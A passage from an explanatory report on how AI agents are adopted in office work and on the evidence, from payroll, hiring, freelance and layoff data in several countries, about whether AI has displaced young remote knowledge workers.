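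This makes a script cheap to run and easy to audit, but setting it up and maintaining it is expensive because someone has to anticipate each variation and repair the script when a form changes. RPA therefore suits frequent, uniform work. An agent can read an invoice it has never seen and start from an ordinary written request, which makes it practical to automate rarer and more varied tasks, such as the sales research in Anthropic's API data, where every potential customer's website is different.

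The disadvantage is that an agent may do the same task differently the next time. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month, and a script can reliably enter 900 of them and pass the other 100 to a clerk. An agent that handled all 1,000 with 98% accuracy would get about 20 wrong, and the clerk would have to check all 1,000 to find them. If the company kept the script and gave the agent only the 100 unusual invoices, the agent would make about two mistakes at the same accuracy. It would probably make more, because unusual invoices are harder, but the clerk would only have to check those 100.

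The two methods can also work in sequence. An agent such as Sai can save its solution as code, so a developer doesn't have to write the script, and someone can test the code before it handles real invoices.

### Why use trails test scores

Agents' failures on long tasks explain part of the gap between test scores and office use. The best agents finish fewer than half of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so companies have little reason to give them such work. But most firms hardly use agents even for short desktop tasks and well-specified documents, which agents already do well. Employers have to provide several things that tests leave out.

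Suppose a supplier emails to say that its bank details have changed, and an agent has to update the payment system. In a benchmark, the designers have already given the agent the accounts, files and rules it needs, but a company has to decide whether to let the agent change bank details. Allowing it means a mistake or a fraudulent email could send money to a criminal, but the agent can't finish the task otherwise. The payment system may also have no API or require a code from an employee's phone.

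An agent may also lack knowledge that an experienced clerk has, for example that a particular supplier never announces changes by email. Anthropic's June report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users on what AI would never be able to do in their jobs. The most common answers were about judgement, awareness of context and reading a situation. Users with at least 15 years' experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than users in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. The experienced users may overrate their own skills, but they may also know about exceptions that nobody has written down.

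Responsibility is another obstacle. If the payment goes astray, the company still owes the supplier, and a manager has to explain why nobody phoned to check. A careful manager will therefore require a person to approve the change. Approval takes time even when the agent is right, and the earlier calculations of review costs show that this can quickly use up the saving.

Connecting agents to other software is probably less of an obstacle than it was. Developers often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for giving agents tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counts about 4,900 of these tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Tools that can change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. In February 2026, AI helped to write 62% of new MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools, so agents are partly removing this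 obstacle themselves. Downloads don't show that a tool is used regularly, though, and permission matters more when a tool can change a payment record.

### How fast could agents spread?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what models can do. In their example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but patients will not benefit much sooner if clinical trials still take years. They think such obstacles can change, and want researchers to ask which ones institutions could safely redesign.

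They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If the same gap exists in offices, high benchmark scores will keep overstating how much work a company can hand over to agents.

The opposing argument is that agents could spread through offices much faster than earlier machines spread through factories. A factory has to install a robot and rearrange the production line around it, whereas a computer-using agent can work through the programs, accounts and message channels that a company already has for its remote staff. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that the web spread quickly in the 1990s because computers, modems and telephone lines were also already in place.

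In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) makes the more radical argument that the whole debate depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AIs. If it will, supervision and coordination are just more tasks for it to learn. But this argument doesn't settle how many years companies will take to reach that point.

Firms' overall use of AI fits the slower view. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, while agents improved a great deal. Adoption was also close to what firms had expected. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to a US government working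 paper reported by TechInformed. However, a firm counts as one AI user whether it uses a chatbot or a hundred agents, so these surveys could miss a rapid change in what AI does.

Growth looks faster over a longer period, but some of the increase may come from a change in survey wording. The American rate appears to have doubled since mid-2025, when it was about 9%. That November, the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in producing goods or services to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

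McKinsey's results give some support to both sides. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in one year, which is fast for office technology. The share of smaller organisations stayed at 22%. They could buy the same models, so the difference must have another cause, possibly money, staff or the amount of suitable work. The 58 companies Anthropic interviewed also said their most valuable uses often required reorganising roles and workplaces, as Kapoor and colleagues would predict.

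Anthropic's experience suggests how both views could be right. Agents spread through the company within months, probably because its staff already worked in software that agents could use. The agents then produced more than people could read. Offices may therefore adopt agents quickly but be slow to rely on their work as long as someone has to check it. Checking would slow them less if agents became reliable enough for people to check only a sample. Most of the survey evidence is from before September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out, so it can't show whether those models have begun to make that possible.

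## Has AI displaced remote knowledge workers so far?

AI has not displaced remote knowledge workers on a scale visible in national employment figures. Employers in the United States and France are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI could do or assist with. AI is probably part of the reason, but no study has settled how much it contributes, and none separates the effect of computer-using agents from that of chatbots and other AI.

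### Why the cause is hard to identify

A payroll record may show that a company employs nine bookkeepers instead of ten, but not whether AI now does the tenth person's work. Researchers therefore usually start by estimating an occupation's AI exposure, which is how much of its work current AI could do or assist with. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains that several prominent studies combine these estimates with employment records to see whether employment fell more in the more exposed occupations.

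Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published one widely used set of scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024). A task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation's score is roughly the average for its tasks. The scores don't measure whether employers use AI. They also predate agents that could do much office work, so they can't link a fall in employment to agents in particular.

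Other changes at about the same time could have hurt young programmers and office workers even without AI. US interest rates began to rise eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Remote work had made it easier to send office jobs abroad. Fortune reported in June 2026 that critics of the AI explanation point to several of these changes.

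### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment had changed since ChatGPT's release. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

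Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the exposed jobs, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. Employment in those jobs was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of the more exposed jobs. Some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have taken the more exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes a home health aide because she can't find an office job widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the more exposed group and raising it in the less exposed one. Workers this young are also a small part of the workforce. In a similar ADP sample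 of 4.6 million people, a gap of this size would amount to roughly 40,000 workers, or just under 1% of the sample.

The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they can't be compared with the 19%.

Two further results suggest that AI plays a part. Using the Anthropic Economic Index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. The decline was steepest in the states that use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed group, but those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

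### How well the result survives other explanations

The table shows how the gap changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for other differences between occupations. It compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, so the starting figure differs slightly from the 19%.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
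|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points |
| Share of job advertisements that offer remote or hybrid work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 points |

With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data no longer rule out a gap of zero.

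Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed and suggest interest rates as an alternative. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, argues that rates don't adequately explain why young workers suffered most. The August results support the reply, since adjusting for rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates had peaked. But the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work.

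Earlier overhiring by technology companies also doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and excluding technology firms reduces it only slightly.

Adjusting for education matters much more, but how to interpret the adjustment is disputed. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the adjustment rightly removes a cause unrelated to AI. But language models are good at textbook knowledge, so AI may hurt graduates' jobs because those jobs depend on formal education. In that case, the adjustment would remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without it as a range, from about 9 to 18 points. Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because exposed jobs also did worse among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

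Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had also diverged before ChatGPT. In the first months of the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. From mid-2020 onwards, it fell by about 30 points on the same measure, ending about 17 points below its level in 2018 and 2019. The end of a pandemic boom could explain the part of the fall that reversed the earlier rise, but not the further 17 points.

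The earlier part of the decline probably had causes other than AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month, with the broadest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. A delayed effect from AI is plausible, since companies needed time to adopt it.

The ADP sample may also overstate the national pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points at ADP's clients but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey's estimate included zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 points for ADP's clients and 21.3 in the survey. The two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the government changed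 how it weights the survey. The result is therefore most reliable for the industries that employ many remote knowledge workers.

### The latest trends, including customer service

The Stanford lab's October update also gives growth rates for young men and women separately.

| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds | Yearly change since November 2022 | Change in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed jobs | −4.5% | −5.4% |
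| Women, least exposed jobs | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed jobs | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed jobs | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Exposed jobs have been shrinking faster, but growth in the least exposed jobs has weakened even more. So among women, the gap between the two groups widened by only 1.8 points in the past year, compared with an average of 5.8 points a year since 2022. Among men, it widened by 4.2 points, compared with an average of 5.2. A general slump in jobs for young people would produce this pattern, but it isn't obvious that AI would. However, the least exposed group has only about 6% of the workers in the sample, so its growth rate may be erratic.

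Among workers of all ages, employment has grown modestly more slowly in the jobs most exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) put yearly growth since ChatGPT's release at 1.1% in the most exposed jobs and 2.0% in the least exposed.

Customer service is the office job in which companies have gone furthest with AI agents. The dashboard shows noticeable declines in customer service employment for workers aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and growth for every older group. If agents were replacing whole support teams at these firms, employment should have fallen for older workers too. Employment among software developers shows a similar pattern by age.

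The decline among young support workers is surprising because, in the earlier study of support staff, an AI assistant helped beginners most, which should have made them more attractive to hire. But if beginners soon work as fast as colleagues with six months' experience, a company may need fewer people. The easiest way to reduce the team is to leave vacancies unfilled, and many of those would have gone to beginners.

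### How hiring can fall while headcount holds steady

A company's headcount changes by the number of people it hires minus the number who leave. Suppose a department has 100 employees, and each year 20 leave and 20 join. The job market then weakens, so only 14 leave and the department hires 14 replacements. It still has 100 employees, but job seekers have 30% fewer openings.

The number of employees aged 22 to 25 can fall even if nobody loses a job. Employees leave this group when they turn 26, so it shrinks unless the company keeps hiring young people. If the company stopped hiring them, the group would be empty within four years.

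Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and departures in the United States had both fallen since 2022. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, whereas widespread dismissals would have raised them. The employment gap between these jobs opened because hiring fell further in the exposed ones. They cite as an exception a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

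France shows the same combination. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, the central bank, that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. But fewer contracts have ended, and firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

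A hiring slump still hurts people looking for work. Displacement can also take years to show up in headcount, because a company that needs fewer people can stop hiring and wait for employees to leave. But the same figures would appear if companies were worried about the economy and employees were afraid to change jobs.

### Studies that find little effect

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not is a direct way to test whether AI is responsible. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard made this comparison for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). According to the Stanford lab's summary, they found the same decline among young workers in exposed jobs as in the United States, but the decline was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were replacing these workers, the decline should have been larger at firms that encouraged its use.

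Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger reached the opposite conclusion with American data in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2026). Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Different definitions of adoption may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Danish employees may use AI whether or not their employer encourages it, so firms that encourage it and firms that don't may be more alike than they seem.

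Neither comparison is an experiment. A firm may adopt AI because it already plans to cut costs, which would exaggerate AI's effect. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, even if it hardly uses AI yet, and a comparison like the Danish one would miss that effect.

Statistics Canada's newest study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment had generally grown since November 2022 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. It could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population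 changes and trade tensions with the United States.

*The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring rather than job losses. Excluding the pandemic, the teenage employment rate has fallen to its lowest in five decades. Teenagers mostly work in shops and restaurants, where AI can do little of the work, so something other than AI must be holding back hiring there.

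Exposure to AI may be making it harder to find work in some occupations in Canada. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in highly exposed occupations, while the rate at which workers leave or lose their jobs has stayed about the same as in other occupations. However, the Bank measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

The newest American evidence on graduates also shows no sudden change. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, by which time they thought AI use might be widespread enough to have a visible effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same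 when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, which added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Stanford study. A graduate who takes a shop job because she can't find an office job is employed, so she does not raise the unemployment rate. But her absence would show up in the Stanford study as lower employment in an exposed occupation.

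### Is remote work itself the cause?

Jobs that people can do from home tend to be more exposed to AI, so researchers can easily mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Young remote workers are harder to train, and a company used to managing people at a distance can hire in a country where wages are lower.

*The Broken Ladder* (2026), by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, used data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. It found that the junior share of hiring had fallen in AI-exposed jobs, but that remote work could explain the pattern. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation offered remote work.

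When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, their gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible with ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They therefore suspect that the two studies' results differ because of their data sets.

The strongest support for an AI effect comes from exposed jobs that people usually do on site. These include bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, under the classification the Stanford study uses. Among these jobs, young people's employment also grew more slowly where exposure was higher, which remote work and offshoring would not easily explain.

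The two causes remain hard to separate for remote workers. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hires in French office jobs, and links the fall to jobs suited to remote work being easier to automate. Its headline says that AI is replacing remote employees first, but the Banque de France's results describe hiring and do not show that AI took over anyone's work.

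### Freelancers and outsourced staff

Freelance platforms provide more direct evidence than payrolls because almost all the work on them is remote. Changes in demand should also appear sooner than they do among employees, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the next job.

Early studies found clear declines in freelance work. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu examined job postings on a large freelance platform. Within about eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing, coding and other work that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% compared with postings for work that relied more on manual skills. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs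 a month and earned about 5% less than other freelancers. Those with strong records were not protected, unlike the experienced employees in the Stanford study.

Agents cannot have caused these losses, because in 2023 they could hardly complete a freelance project. Clients probably used chatbots to write the text themselves. AI can therefore displace freelancers without being able to do their whole job, if it makes the task easy enough for the client. The studies measure demand on one platform at a time, so they can't show whether the freelancers found other work.

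Outsourcing employment can help to distinguish the effects of AI from those of offshoring. If American companies were moving support jobs abroad, employment should grow in the countries that receive them, whereas if AI were taking over the work, it should fall there too. The Philippine outsourcing industry's association counted about 1.8 million workers in 2024, up from 1.7 million in 2023. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, estimated that the industry had added 126,000 jobs in the year to March 2025, for a total of 5.8 million.

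Outsourcing was therefore still growing more than two years after ChatGPT's release, which rules out a collapse in that period. The growth is also compatible with some offshoring from richer countries. But the totals combine call centres with programming and other services, so growth elsewhere could hide a decline in simple support work. Both counts are too old to reflect the agents that companies adopted in 2026.

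### What layoff counts measure

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so AI would account for about 0.3% of the total if these attributions were accurate and complete.

Some job cuts attributed to AI probably had other causes. Blaming AI lets a company look modern instead of admitting to weak sales or overhiring, which would make it look badly run. The French treasury's economics department, DG Trésor, notes that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. Amazon acknowledged that its cuts reversed excessive hiring during the pandemic, according to The Globe and Mail. Announced cuts may also not last, as Commonwealth Bank's reversal showed. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case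 AI is the reason for the layoffs but does none of the former employees' work.

Layoff counts also miss much of AI's possible effect on employment. They leave out vacancies that companies never fill, which is mainly how employers adjusted in the American and French data. They also omit freelancers who get fewer jobs and outsourced staff whose employer loses a contract. Smaller firms rarely announce layoffs or give a public reason for them.

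A survey of workers produced a much larger number. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Among roughly 160 million US workers, 3% would be nearly five million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But the 3% is only about 40 respondents, and workers may not know why their employer cut their job. About 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement, and 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI.

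Employers report little change. In a survey of 462 Canadian organisations by the consultancy Mercer, only 1% gave AI and automation as a reason for hiring less in the past year, according to HRD's *How is AI having an impact on hiring plans in Canada?*. Another 62% said hiring had not changed significantly despite their use of AI. The Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because firms that are already growing may have more money to spend on it.

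Comparing employment with output can help check what companies say. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming fell over two years in France and the United States, while the value the industry produced rose. If weak demand were the only cause, output should have fallen too. Labour-saving AI could explain how fewer people produced more, but so could other gains in efficiency.

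### Which evidence identifies displacement most directly?

None of these studies identifies displacement directly. To do so, a study would have to observe an AI taking over particular work, and either the person who did that work losing it or an employer cancelling a vacancy for it. The table ranks the evidence from most to least direct.

| Evidence | Main finding | What it fails to observe |
|---|---|---|
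| Comparisons of firms that do and don't adopt AI | Fewer junior workers at US adopters, no difference in Denmark | Why firms adopted AI, and which work it took over |
| Freelance platforms before and after ChatGPT | Less demand for writing and coding | Whether clients used AI, and where freelancers went |
| Payroll and hiring data by exposure | Fewer young workers in exposed US jobs, fewer young hires in French ones | Whether the employers used AI |
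| Reasons given by employers and workers | From 208,000 layoffs to several million lost jobs | Whether the stated reason is true |
| National and industry totals | No widespread fall in employment | Small groups, unfilled vacancies and causes |

Firm comparisons come first because they measure AI use at the same employers whose staffing they follow, but their results conflict. The payroll and hiring data are less direct, though they show the same group affected in two countries with very different labour laws. A decline in openings for young office workers is therefore more certain than its cause. The totals at the bottom are the weakest evidence about causes, but they limit how large the effect could be. If AI had already taken over a large share of remote knowledge work, employment in the most exposed American jobs would probably not have grown by 4%.
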